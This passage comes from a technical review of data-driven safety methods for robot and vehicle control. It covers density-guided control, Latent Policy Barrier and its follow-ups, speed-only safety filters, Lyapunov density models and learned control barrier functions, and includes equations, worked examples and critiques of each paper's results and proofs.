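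This guarantee covers almost every starting state, whereas control invariance must hold for every state in the region. With the simplest control law, u = ∇ρ, a point stops in front of a round obstacle if the obstacle is centered on the straight line from the starting point to the target. Moyalan and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect models, but it assumes that the slope of Ψ is at most a constant times Ψ. Ψ can't satisfy this assumption because it must fall to zero at the edge of every obstacle, and a function with such a bound on its slope can't reach zero within a finite distance.

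A designed density does not remove the problem of undrivable directions either. In their tests with a bicycle model, the team computes a velocity for a point that can move in any direction and uses a separate tracking controller to make the bicycle follow it. *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions* (Narayanan, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) builds the condition into a planner that looks several steps ahead. For the paper's unicycle, whose actions change speed and heading, the condition becomes a rule that ρ must not decrease from one step to the next. If ρ depends only on position, a unicycle that is already rolling away from its target breaks this rule at the next step whatever action it takes. The paper leaves the proof that the planner can always find a permitted action to later work.

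## Bringing a camera-based policy back to familiar states

A robot arm trained on camera images often has no known dynamics, simulator or list of obstacles, which rules out time-reversal control and hand-designed densities. Such arms usually learn by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to output the action a demonstrator took when the camera showed a similar image.

### How a small error grows

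A cloned policy never copies the demonstrator perfectly. A slightly wrong action moves the arm to a place the demonstrator never visited, so the next image is a little unfamiliar and the next action is likely to be worse. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first one, it will spend an average of about 70 steps lost in a 400-step task. If it could recover within one step, the average would be 0.4. Doubling the length of the task would more than triple the average without recovery, but only double it with one-step recovery.

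The best-known remedy is DAgger (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011). The policy runs, an expert gives the right action for the states it reaches, and the policy is trained again with these corrections. This takes a lot of human work. Sun and Song (2025) add in *Latent Policy Barrier* that the corrections can also make the training data less consistent, which hurts precise imitation. Their method, LPB, therefore trains the policy only on clean demonstrations and uses messier data to train a second network to predict what actions lead to.

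### Measuring closeness in features

To bring the arm back, a method has to measure how far the arm has strayed. Pixel differences are a poor measure because switching on a lamp changes every pixel although nothing has moved, while sliding a cup two centimetres changes only a few pixels but makes the gripper miss it. The methods therefore compare features, which are shorter lists of numbers that a network called an encoder computes from each image.

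Whether the correction helps can depend on the encoder. Sun and Song tried three encoders on two simulated tasks: Square, in which an arm fits a nut over a peg, and Transport, in which two arms hand over a hammer. Without correction, the policy succeeded in 56% of runs on Square and 68% on Transport. LPB raised these rates to 65% and 85% with features from the policy's own encoder, and to 61% and 79% with features from DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder. With an encoder trained to reconstruct the image, the rates were 47% and 68%, so the correction lowered success on Square and left it unchanged on Transport.

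Sun and Song suggest that the policy's encoder does best because it keeps what matters for choosing actions. This is a drawback for safety. If no demonstration showed a hand on the table, training did not require the encoder to represent one, so an image with a hand in it may get an encoding close to those of familiar images.

### Latent Policy Barrier step by step

The base policy is a diffusion policy, which generates actions the way Diffuser generates plans. It uses 100 rounds of noise removal to produce a chunk of 16 or 32 actions from the last two observations. The robot executes the first 8 or 15 actions, and then the policy generates a new chunk. The encoder h and the policy are trained together, using only the expert demonstrations.

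The dynamics model d takes the current features z = h(o) and a chunk of actions A, and predicts the features of the image at the end of the chunk. Training minimises

‖h(o_future) − d(z, A)‖²

with the encoder frozen. If the encoder could change, it could make this error zero by giving every image the same features. The model learns from the demonstrations and from 150 to 270 rollouts, which are runs by half-trained versions of the policy. Failed runs stay in, and nobody has to label them.

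LPB also stores the features of every expert image. The distance from z to the nearest of them, z_NN, measures unfamiliarity:

δ(z) = ‖z − z_NN‖²

Each time the robot plans, LPB computes δ for the current image. Below a threshold τ, the policy acts alone. Above it, LPB steps in during the last ten rounds of noise removal, when the chunk already resembles a real movement. The dynamics model predicts where the current chunk would lead, and LPB changes the policy's noise estimate ε to

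ε + η √(1 − ᾱ) ∇_A δ(d(z, A))

Here η sets the strength and ᾱ comes from the noise schedule. The policy subtracts the estimated noise, so the added term moves the actions towards a more familiar outcome. (The published formula has a minus sign, which would do the opposite of what the text describes.)

CDSA adjusts a finished action with a score learned on state vectors. LPB's gradient passes through the dynamics model, so it depends on where the whole chunk leads, and the policy still has several rounds to turn the adjusted chunk into something the expert might have done. Those remaining rounds appear to matter, because when Sun and Song ran plain gradient descent on the actions instead, success fell from 85% to 73% on Transport and from 39% to 26% on Tool Hang, in which an arm assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. The Tool Hang result was no better than the policy alone.

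LPB's name alludes to control barrier functions, which keep a system inside a region by constraining its actions. LPB only pulls the robot towards the data and doesn't guarantee that it will stay nearby. When τ was too low, this pull sometimes made the robot stall while inserting the hook in Tool Hang.

### Success rates, and two attempts to repeat them

The main tests were in simulation and used about 40 demonstrations per task, except in Libero-10, which had 50 for each of its ten tasks. Each result is averaged over three versions of the policy and 50 starting positions.

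| Task | Policy alone | Retrained on successful rollouts | LPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

Retraining on only the successful rollouts gave an average improvement of about 7 points, compared with 12 for LPB, but someone has to identify the successes. Retraining on all rollouts, failures included, made the policy worse on every task. CCIL, which generates artificial corrections near the demonstrations, clearly beat the plain policy only on Square. Conservative Q-learning scored zero on every task except Push-T.

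On a real arm that had to thread a belt around two pulleys, LPB succeeded in 30 of 40 runs and the policy alone in 22. In another test, the arm started with its camera pointing away from both the cup and the saucer. With the policy alone, the arm kept moving the wrong way until it reached a joint limit. With LPB, it tilted the camera down until the table came into view, because the expert images showed the table.

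For the belt task, the dynamics model needed 400 rollouts on the real robot. An ordinary log doesn't contain such runs, so someone has to collect them by letting a half-trained policy move the robot. Learning from a fixed dataset was meant to avoid this kind of experiment.

Two later papers tested LPB or a close version of it. *ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect over 2,500 simulated runs per task. Success went from 56.3% to 56.1% on Square and from 46.6% to 48.4% on Transport, and stayed at 3.1% on Tool Hang. The policies were trained on 30, 10 and 80 demonstrations respectively, and one that succeeds 3% of the time may be too weak for guidance to help. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (An, Jia and colleagues, 2026) started the robot arms in unfamiliar poses. LPB-style guidance raised success by 4 to 18 points on the same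 three tasks, but added nothing on average on four household tasks.

### Training on the recoveries

Lin and colleagues think the nearest expert image can be a bad target because it may belong to another stage of the task. An empty gripper above the table looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. ReGuide groups the expert features into four phases, ordered by time, and measures the distance only to targets from the current phase. It also adds an upper threshold on this distance, beyond which it stops guiding the policy because the dynamics model is unreliable that far from its data. On Transport, guidance gained 1.4 points with only a lower threshold and 4.4 with both.

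This guidance added 0.7 to 4.8 points when used only while the robot runs. ReGuide's main idea is to keep the guided runs that succeed and train the policy on them. A recovered run shows where the policy tends to drift and which actions brought it back, information that is missing from the original demonstrations.

| Task (demonstrations) | Policy alone | Guided, not retrained | Retrained with unguided runs | Retrained with guided runs |
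|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can (15) | 49.2% | 50.1% | 57.6% | 67.6% |
| Square (30) | 56.3% | 58.4% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Transport (10) | 46.6% | 51.4% | 59.2% | 68.2% |

Both retrained policies received as many extra runs as there were demonstrations, so comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of guidance. Guided runs did better in all 12 comparisons that Lin and colleagues made with equal amounts of data. On Tool Hang, which had no such comparison, two rounds of guided training raised success from 3% to 24%.

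The best final scores (72.3% on Can, 73.4% on Square and 70.6% on Transport) are less reliable, because each is the best of several training runs. On Square, further training lowered the 71.4% policy's score to 65.3% with 15 new guided runs and 66.0% with 30, but raised it to 73.4% with 45. Lin and colleagues tested only in simulation, where 2,500 test runs are enough to choose which version to keep, but that many would be impractical on a real arm.

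### Correcting the prediction after each chunk

LPB and ReGuide both depend on a dynamics model that may be wrong in unfamiliar states. After every executed chunk, though, the camera shows what really happened. An and colleagues use the difference to correct the next prediction without retraining the model. They keep a running estimate z̄, which starts at the observed features and afterwards moves only by the corrected predictions. The gap between z and z̄ accumulates past errors, and a fraction c of it goes into the next prediction:

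d(z, A) + c(z − z̄)

If the model underestimates the change in one feature by 1 at every step and c is 0.5, the prediction errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on towards zero. An and colleagues prove that the prediction error goes to zero whenever the model's own error settles to a constant. If the model's error instead changes sign at every step, the correction comes one step late and makes the prediction error a third larger than it would be without the correction. A gripper that keeps making and breaking contact could produce nearly this pattern.

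The correction is also the same for every candidate action, so it improves the predicted end point but can't improve the model's estimate of how a different action would move it. The guidance gradient depends on both, which may be why accuracy and success don't always rise together. On Square, with the arm's starting joint angles disturbed by about 0.1 radians, feedback cut the prediction error by 73%, but guidance succeeded in 40% of runs with or without it. On Transport, feedback raised success from 46% to 54%, and on Tool Hang from 22% to 32%. Giving more weight to features that respond to the robot's actions added another 4 to 6 percentage points on each task.

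Across seven simulated tasks with unfamiliar starting poses, the full method averaged 52% success, against 40% for the policy alone and 45% for LPB-style guidance. The gains on a real robot were larger. From unfamiliar poses, it put a peach in a box in 16 of 20 trials instead of 8, and opened a drawer in 14 instead of 4. From familiar poses, it succeeded one more time on each task.

All of these methods look only one chunk ahead. *GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a value function that estimates how unfamiliar later states will become and whether the task will succeed, and uses its gradient to guide the policy. On four simulated tasks with a robot hand, GUARD averaged 96% under normal dynamics and 80% under disturbed ones. The best of six alternatives, including LPB, averaged 75% and 60%. GUARD needs a signal for task success and several thousand practice runs per task.

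### When the safety correction causes the drift

If a person reaches across the table while the arm is working, a typical safety filter moves the arm out of the way, perhaps to a position that appears in no demonstration, and the policy has to continue from there. This prevents a collision but causes the kind of deviation that LPB is meant to correct.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing only the arm's speed. Its filter, PACS, turns the policy's chunk into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, it checks whether the arm could go a little further and still stop in time. Safe MPD's shield makes the same kind of check, but PACS allows for anything the person might do within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. If the check fails, the arm brakes along the same path. The real-robot policies receive joint angles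 and images but no speeds, so slowing or stopping the arm doesn't give them unfamiliar inputs.

In simulation, a ball moved over the table while the arm attempted three tasks, with 100 runs per task. The average success rate was 4% with a barrier-function filter that could push the arm off its path, 69% with PACS under the same no-contact rule, and 70% with the same controller as PACS when the filter was off. The paper's headline advantage of 68 points comes from a version of PACS that permits gentle contact. The simulated policies received object positions instead of images. When a real arm with cameras sorted blocks next to a person, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and the barrier-function filter in 43%.

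Braking works well here because a stationary arm counts as safe. Ku and Lyu (2026) point out in *PC-Diffuser* that emergency braking can itself be dangerous in traffic. Their filter for driving planners also leaves the steering alone, but it adjusts the speed at every denoising step, so the planner can adapt the rest of the plan. In the 68 simulated scenarios where the original planner had collided, the filter reduced the collision rate to 10.3%, compared with 74% to 89% for the alternative methods. Applying the filter only to the finished plan gave a collision rate of 16.9%.

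Those scenarios make up about 7% of a standard test set, Val14. Over the whole set, the driving score rose from 0.83 to 0.88, and the 68 scenarios account for most of the gain. The filter therefore seems to have done little harm in the other scenarios, although Ku and Lyu don't report collisions separately for the full set. The planner works from tracked vehicle positions, not camera images, and produces about two plans a second.

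The accompanying safety proof is weaker than these results. It shows that a permitted speed always exists, because the car can choose zero. The proof doesn't account for other vehicles, which can hit a stationary car. It also doesn't limit how quickly the speed may drop, so a car moving at 20 m/s, 10 m from a wall, would satisfy the proof by stopping instantly.

### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

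Römer and colleagues counted completed tasks and safe completions separately. Without a filter, the policies on the real arm completed 79% of their runs on average, and every run broke the safety rule at some point. With PACS, they completed 80% with no violations. A violation means the arm was moving too fast for a contact that could have happened, not that it hit anyone. The guarantee depends on the sensors locating the person to within a known error.

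The results for LPB, ReGuide and the feedback model include success rates but no such second count. The disturbances in their tests were mostly noisy actions or unusual starting poses, and a run counted as a success if the robot finished the job. A run that stops harmlessly halfway therefore counts as a failure, the same as one that fails because the robot breaks something. ReGuide also uses task success to choose its training data. If the arm knocks over a glass on its way back to a familiar pose and then finishes the task, the run is added to the training set as an example to imitate.

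## Finding a region the system can stay in

A density threshold alone is not enough to keep a system near its data. For example, a controller might have to choose between two actions. Action A has density 0.5 in the data, but it leads to a state where every available action has density 0.01. Action B has density 0.2, and after it the controller can keep choosing actions with density 0.2 forever. If the controller compares only the densities of the next action, it will choose A.

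A better rule judges each action by the least familiar state on the best path that follows it. Negative log-density is higher for less familiar states, and its worst value is −log 0.01 = 4.6 after A and −log 0.2 = 1.6 after B, so B is the better action under this rule.

Score-Guided Planning adds up the log-densities along the path, which also favours B here. But many familiar steps in a sum can make up for a very unfamiliar one. If A led to ten steps at density 0.5 and then one at 0.01, its total negative log-density would be 11.5, against 17.7 for eleven steps of B. The sum would then favour A, even though the worst value after A would still be 4.6.

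### The lowest density still ahead

Kang and colleagues build this rule into a function they call a Lyapunov density model (LDM). The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system stays near a resting point. The least restrictive LDM is

G(x, u) = min over future actions of max over t ≥ 0 of −log p(xₜ, uₜ)

where the path starts with action u in state x. To calculate it, one starts with G = −log p and repeatedly applies the update

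G(x, u) ← max { −log p(x, u), min over u′ of G(x′, u′) }, with x′ = f(x, u)

The new value is the larger of the present pair's unfamiliarity and the best value still achievable from the next state. In the example, the first update raises A's value from 0.69 to 4.6 and leaves B's at 1.6. Each update carries a bad value back by one step, so a dead end 50 steps away takes 50 updates to affect the present pair's value. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards in a similar way, but starts from failure states instead of regions where data is sparse.

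Suppose that G(x, u) ≤ −log c for some density level c. By the update, some next action has a value of G no higher than G(x, u), so the controller can take it and repeat the argument at the next state. Since G is never below −log p, the density stays at c or above. The pairs with G ≤ −log c therefore form a control-invariant set of states and actions. This guarantee requires the exact density, deterministic dynamics and an exact value of G. The controller must also start inside the set and choose actions that keep it there.

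How much of the data passes this test depends on the behaviour policy. Kang and colleagues show this with a system that spirals away from the origin unless a controller holds it back. When the data came from random actions centred on zero, only a very small set near the origin was invariant at a high density level, because staying in the rest of the dense region takes larger actions than the data usually contained. When the data came from a noisy controller that stabilised the system, most of the dense region was invariant.

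Planning further ahead with an ordinary density threshold doesn't remove the problem. For any planning horizon H, Kang and colleagues construct a dataset that makes this approach fail. The system starts at zero on a line of whole numbers and earns a reward for moving right. The recorded paths to the right have acceptable density for H steps, then reach a position where the data are spread thinly over many actions. On the left is a position where the system can stay at a reasonable density. A planner that looks H steps ahead doesn't detect the low density on the right, so it moves right, and after the first step the data contain no action that leads back. The LDM rules out that first step for any H.

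### Learning the function from a log

For their two-dimensional example, Kang and colleagues computed G on a grid of about four million points in about a minute. Their general method instead uses neural networks, starting with a normalising flow that learns the full density. A second network learns G from recorded transitions, which supply the next state x′ without a dynamics model. A policy network searches for the action with the lowest G.

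Training includes a conservative Q-learning term that raises G at randomly sampled actions, to stop the search over actions from exploiting errors in G at actions not in the data. A planner then uses a separate learned dynamics model to search for high-reward actions that satisfy G ≤ −log c.

The theoretical analysis also uses a discount γ below one, which multiplies the future value in each update. Discounting can hide the dead ends that the LDM is supposed to reveal. If γ = 0.9 and A keeps the density at 0.5 until it drops to 0.01, a drop ten or more steps away has a discounted value below 1.61, B's value, so the rule picks A again. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens with time when γ is below one. They used γ = 1 in two of their three experiments and 0.9 in the third.

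Their error bounds have other weaknesses. The main bound contains a factor R, defined as the largest ratio of a later density to the starting density, but the proof needs the inverse, the starting density divided by a later one. If any sequence of actions leads from the data to a state-action pair with zero density, this inverse is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. Defining R over only the sequences used in the proof might fix this. The guarantee for an individual starting point also assumes that states and actions are discrete. For continuous ones, the paper bounds only the volume of the region in which G may be badly wrong.

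### Hopping, landing and blood sugar

Kang and colleagues tested the LDM on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged robot to a chosen position, landing a spacecraft on a chosen pad, and keeping a patient's blood sugar near a target. The logs contained between 1 million and 8.5 million transitions. They compared the LDM with methods that limited the planner using a plain density threshold, methods that limited it using the disagreement between five dynamics models, and methods that didn't limit it.

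With the best threshold for each method, the LDM earned the highest median reward on all three tasks. With a loose threshold, the hopping robot exploited errors in the model and fell over. It hopped to the goal with a middle value and stood still with a strict one.

Two details make the comparison less convincing. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the density threshold could not detect trouble two steps away. A longer horizon would still fail on the constructed dataset but might have done better on these tasks. In the hopping and landing tasks, the team also assigned an artificially low density to the points where runs had ended early, which gave the LDM information about failures that the plain density model apparently lacked. However, the LDM also did best on the blood-sugar task, which had no such labels.

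### What a barrier has to satisfy

An LDM requires an estimate of the full density. If an engineer needs only one region, it is enough to learn its boundary. A control barrier function B is positive or zero inside the region and negative outside. For dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, every state in the region must have some permitted action u with

∇B(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + γ(B(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which B changes. The function γ (unrelated to the discount) is zero at zero and increases with B. The condition lets B fall quickly while the system is deep inside the region but doesn't let it fall at all on the boundary, so the system can't leave the region.

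The car and the wall have a barrier that can be worked out by hand. With distance d, speed v and brakes that can slow the car by 8 m/s², use

B = d − v²/16

which is the distance left over after a full stop. If γ(B) = B, measured per second, the condition becomes u ≤ 8B/v − 8, where u is the acceleration. At 20 m/s, a car 45 m from the wall may hold its speed. At 35 m it must brake at 4 m/s² or more, and at 25 m it must brake fully.

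The barrier has to include the braking distance, because the distance d alone is not a valid barrier. The rate of change of d is −v, which the current action can't affect, so no action satisfies the condition when d is 10 m and v is 20 m/s.

The safety filter takes the action u_ref that the controller proposes and solves

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖² subject to the barrier condition

If the controller proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 35 m, the filter returns −4 m/s². A large enough proposed action can outweigh the correction in CDSA, but not here, because the barrier condition is a constraint. But if B is wrong, the filter will enforce the wrong boundary just as strictly.

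### Demonstrations with a proof

In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) learn a barrier from recorded safe behaviour when the dynamics f and g are known. They say they were the first to learn provably safe barriers from data.

They draw a small ball around every recorded state and call the union of the balls D. All of D must lie inside the set of states that violate no requirement, so the engineer has to know that set. Around D they place a thin layer N and sample artificial points from it. These points need no recorded actions, so a computer can generate them. The learned function h then has to meet three requirements:

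- h is above a positive margin at every recorded state.
- h is negative throughout the layer N.
- Each recorded action satisfies the barrier condition in its state.

The layer N keeps the system in D. To leave D, the system would have to pass through N, where h is negative, and the barrier condition prevents h from falling below zero. The expert's recorded actions help because the condition requires only that some suitable action exist, and each recorded action is an example of one.

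Training checks these requirements at a finite number of points. The proof extends them to the points in between using limits on how fast h and the dynamics can change and a condition on how densely the data cover the region.

It also follows that an incomplete recording can make the requirements impossible to meet. Suppose a recording ends with the car moving at 10 m/s, and each ball extends the recorded positions by half a metre. The car can't stop within half a metre, so unless other recordings cover the rest of the stop, it will leave D whatever it does. No function can then meet all the requirements with that last state included.

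Robey and colleagues verified every condition of their theorem on a two-dimensional problem. They also taught two simulated aircraft to avoid each other, using demonstrations from a known barrier function and from people playing a video game.

*Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) requires only an approximate model of the dynamics and allows the controller to use camera images. The engineer has to supply upper limits on the errors in the dynamics model and in the state estimated from the images. The proof also assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state. A single photograph doesn't satisfy this for a moving car because it doesn't show the speed, though a sequence of images can.

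### Making negative examples from safe data

Castañeda and colleagues don't assume that the dynamics are known, so they lose the proof that relied on that assumption. They argue that finding the edge of the data, as Robey and colleagues do, doesn't scale to large datasets. Their method computes features from each image and learns dynamics for those features of the form f(x) + g(x)u. This form keeps the filter a quadratic program, and a complete decision takes less than 5 milliseconds.

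To make negative examples from a log of safe runs, they first fit a behaviour-cloning model that gives the density of each action in a given state, π(u | x). For a recorded state, they draw random actions and keep those whose density is below a threshold. The dynamics model moves the state forward by one step under each of these actions, and the results become the negative examples. The loss has three terms:

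- max(0, ε − B(x)) for recorded states
- max(0, ε + B(x)) for the negative examples
- max(0, ε − [∇B · (f + gu) + γ(B)]) for recorded pairs of states and actions

Each term becomes zero once its requirement holds with a margin ε, which can differ between terms. The last term covers every recorded action, not just one per state, so the set of permitted actions stays as large as the data allow.

This method still models a density, but only over actions. Each experiment had two action variables, and the model is a mixture of Gaussians, whose normalising constant is known. This is much easier than estimating a density over images. But the team trained the action model on the simulator's true state, so the experiments don't show that this step works from images alone.

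An unlikely action doesn't always lead to an unfamiliar state. Suppose drivers in a log often travel at 10 m/s and almost never brake hard at 11 m/s. Hard braking at 11 m/s takes the car to about 10 m/s, so the method labels one of the most common speeds in the log as unsafe. The loss then pushes B both up and down at that speed.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter in two simulations. In one, a round robot moved through a room with an obstacle in the middle, seen from above. In the other, a car with a forward-facing camera drove through a corridor with four right-angled turns, while its controller only commanded it to go straight. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. Intervention is the total squared change to the controller's actions.

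| Filter | Robot: time in violation | Robot: intervention | Car: time in collision | Car: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 0 | 81.0% | 0 |
| Learned barrier | 0.3% | 109 | 1.6% | 278 |
| Action density, strictest threshold | 2.5% | 189 | 8.8% | 751 |
| Model disagreement, best threshold | 42.9% | 53 | 78.6% | 43 |

The action-density filter uses the same behaviour-cloning model as the barrier but evaluates only the present action. The barrier did better with much less intervention, which suggests that considering where an action leads is worthwhile. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because when the other two filters found no permitted action among 200 random candidates, they let the controller's action through unchanged, which may have been when a correction was most needed.

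The robot was also an easy test because its commands set its velocity directly, so it could stop immediately. The car was harder because its simulator included momentum. A person drove the car to collect the data and made sure that no recording included a state where a crash was already unavoidable.

### Lowering the barrier where there are no data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, avoid labelling unfamiliar states as unsafe. Their log contains both safe and unsafe states, each with a label, and ordinary loss terms make B positive on the safe ones and negative on the unsafe ones. They then add a term that lowers B where it might be too optimistic. At each safe state x, they draw random actions v, predict the next states x′ᵥ with a learned dynamics model, and add

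τ log Σᵥ exp(B(x′ᵥ)/τ)

to the loss, averaged over the safe states and multiplied by a weight. This is a soft maximum, so the highest values get the strongest push down. With τ = 0.7 and three predicted states whose values are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, the last one gets 63% of the push.

Some random actions lead to familiar safe states, and the term lowers B there too, but the labelled data at those states raise it again. Unfamiliar states have no such data, so B falls there. Overlap with safe data therefore does less harm than labelling the same states "unsafe" would.

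An ablation supports this reasoning. Tabbara and Sibai labelled every state reached by a random action as unsafe, then trained a barrier with those labels. On a simulated swimming robot, the resulting filter led to more than four times as many safety violations as no filter at all.

The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which also raises the values of recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai omit that step because they want the labelled data to set the values at familiar states. When they restored it in a navigation task with camera images, collisions rose from 1.3% to 46.7% of runs.

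### The results against other barriers

The main comparisons include a plain barrier, trained with the same loss but without the conservative term, and an in-distribution barrier, trained with the method of Castañeda and colleagues. The navigation figures below are averages over two imitation policies. Those for the swimming and hopping robots, which had to obey a speed limit, are averages over five policies. A cost of 1 means the robot exceeded the speed limit for 20 time steps in an episode.

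| Test | No filter | Plain barrier | Conservative barrier | In-distribution barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation from images: runs with a collision | 29% | 11% | 0% | 12% |
| Navigation from images: runs that reached the goal | 95% | 73% | 90% | 97% |
| Swimmer: cost | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 5.1 |
| Swimmer: reward | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hopper: cost | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 2.23 |
| Hopper: reward | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

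The plain barrier is the fairest comparison because it differs only in the added term. The term helped most in the navigation task and on the swimmer, and only slightly on the hopper. In a simpler navigation task, where the filter received the position directly, both barriers prevented every collision over 500 runs per policy.

Both robots were less safe with the in-distribution barrier than with no filter. In the simpler navigation task, only 6% of its runs reached the goal. Tabbara and Sibai attribute that failure to closely spaced trajectories, which made the negative examples overlap with safe data. The method was also at a disadvantage throughout because it was designed for logs of safe runs and doesn't use the unsafe labels.

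The benchmark counts any cost below 1 as safe, which allows up to 19 steps above the speed limit. With the conservative barrier, the swimmer still exceeded the limit on about 12 steps per episode.

If a log has safety labels, an engineer could also train a policy to imitate the safe runs. On the hopper, this policy had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.57 without a filter, and adding the conservative barrier left both almost unchanged. Imitation alone was not enough in navigation from images, where 22% of the policy's runs ended in a collision without the barrier and none did with it.

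Tabbara and Sibai selected the best settings and training checkpoints for the two robots. They don't say how they judged which were best, so the doubt about CDSA's coefficients applies here too.

The labels also have to be right. In these tests, a state was unsafe if the system was breaking a rule at that moment. Such labels would mark the car at 10 m and 20 m/s as safe, and the loss would make B positive there. To avoid this, someone would have to label as unsafe the states from which a crash is unavoidable, but learning the barrier was supposed to do much of that work. Tabbara and Sibai say that methods that work backwards from known failures may be needed when such labels are missing, and other researchers have learned barriers from partly labelled logs.

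### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | What it learns | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM (Kang and colleagues) | The lowest density still ahead, for every state and action | Recorded transitions and an estimate of the full density | With an exact function, the system can stay above the chosen density forever |
| Barrier from demonstrations (Robey and colleagues) | A boundary around the recorded states | Exact dynamics, safe demonstrations and the set of permitted states | The region is control-invariant if the data and the learned function pass a set of checks |
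| Robust barrier (Lindemann and colleagues) | A boundary that allows for model and measurement errors | Safe demonstrations, approximate models and limits on their errors | The same, for any error within the limits |
| In-distribution barrier (Castañeda and colleagues) | A boundary, usually in a compressed version of the images | Safe demonstrations and an action-density model | Nothing, because training enforces the conditions only at individual points |
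| Conservative barrier (Tabbara and Sibai) | A boundary, lowered where there are no data | Recorded actions, with states labelled safe or unsafe | Nothing |

Neither Castañeda and colleagues nor Tabbara and Sibai tested their barriers against an LDM, so the experiments don't show how much performance is lost by skipping the full density. An LDM has the practical advantage of containing a region for every density level, so an engineer who finds the controller too aggressive can choose a higher level without retraining. Raising the threshold on a barrier from zero to one doesn't have the same effect, because the barrier condition allows B to fall as long as it is positive. A system could start with B above one and later have no way to keep it there.

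## When the data contain unsafe behaviour

The main objection to steering by density is that density measures how often the system visited each state, but not whether those visits ended well. If a half-trained policy collected the data, or a robot learned its task by trial and error, the log can contain many crashes, and some of its most common states may be dangerous.

### A score that points at the hazard

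Suppose that 90% of the recorded states lie around a hazard at x = 0 and 10% around a safe place at x = 4. Each group forms a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the machine is at x = 1.5. The two groups contribute to the density there in the ratio 0.9 exp(−1.5²/2) to 0.1 exp(−2.5²/2), so the hazardous group has about 98.5% of the weight. The score is the weighted average of the two centres minus the current position:

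s(1.5) ≈ 0.985 × 0 + 0.015 × 4 − 1.5 ≈ −1.44

A controller that follows this score drives into the hazard. The score's value is exact, so a better network or a longer log of the same kind would not change its direction. At x = 1.5, the score points towards the hazard whenever more than about 18% of the data lie around it, so this can happen even when most of the log is from elsewhere.

If someone labels the states as safe or unsafe, each group has its own score. At 1.5 the safe score is +2.5 and the unsafe score is −1.5, and the difference points towards safety:

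∇ log p_safe(x) − ∇ log p_unsafe(x) = 2.5 − (−1.5) = +4

The 90% and 10% shares no longer matter. An engineer can get this direction without estimating either density, because a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart learns log p_safe − log p_unsafe plus a constant.

Labels supplement a measure of familiarity but can't replace it. In this example the difference is +4 everywhere, even at x = 40, where there are no data, so a controller that followed it alone would pass the safe place and keep going. If the controller follows the sum of the safe score and the difference, (4 − x) + 4, it settles at x = 8, four standard deviations past the safe place. With a weight of 0.1 on the difference, it settles at x = 4.4.

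### Labels for whole trajectories

It is often easiest to get one label for each run. Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, use a log that records a cost at each step, for instance 1 whenever a robot breaks a speed limit. Their method, TraC, labels a run undesirable if its total cost is above a chosen threshold. It then ranks the remaining runs by reward and labels the lowest-ranked ones undesirable and the highest-ranked ones desirable.

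TraC then trains a policy π that also serves as the classifier. The score of a run is

ψ = α Σₜ γᵗ log [ π(uₜ | xₜ) / π_ref(uₜ | xₜ) ]

where α is a positive scale, γ is a discount and π_ref is a policy that imitates the whole log. The score is high if π is more likely than π_ref to take the recorded actions. Dividing by π_ref removes the effect of how common those actions are, much as the difference of scores did in the hazard example. A logistic function turns ψ into the probability that the run is desirable, and training adjusts π until these probabilities match the labels. The logistic function also keeps training stable. Lowering log π directly on bad runs could go on for ever, because a logarithm has no lower bound.

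Gong and colleagues tested TraC on DSRL, a public benchmark with logs from 38 simulated tasks in three environments. The table gives the average reward, followed by the cost as a multiple of the permitted amount.

| Environment | Imitate every run | Imitate safe runs only | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.52 |
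| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

The first column is good evidence for the objection. Policies that stayed close to all the logged data had two to three times the permitted cost. Removing the unsafe runs fixed most of this, but the resulting policies were cautious and collected little reward, especially in the driving tasks. TraC collected more reward in all three environments and stayed within the cost limit on average, though in SafetyGymnasium its cost was higher than that of plain imitation of the safe runs.

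TraC depends heavily on the imitation step that produces π_ref. Without it, the average cost over the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks rose from 0.52 to 2.71, and the reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Policies trained only on undesirable runs earned very little reward, and on one task also had a very high cost, because avoiding the recorded behaviour does not determine what to do instead. Training only on desirable runs worked much better, and training on both kinds worked best.

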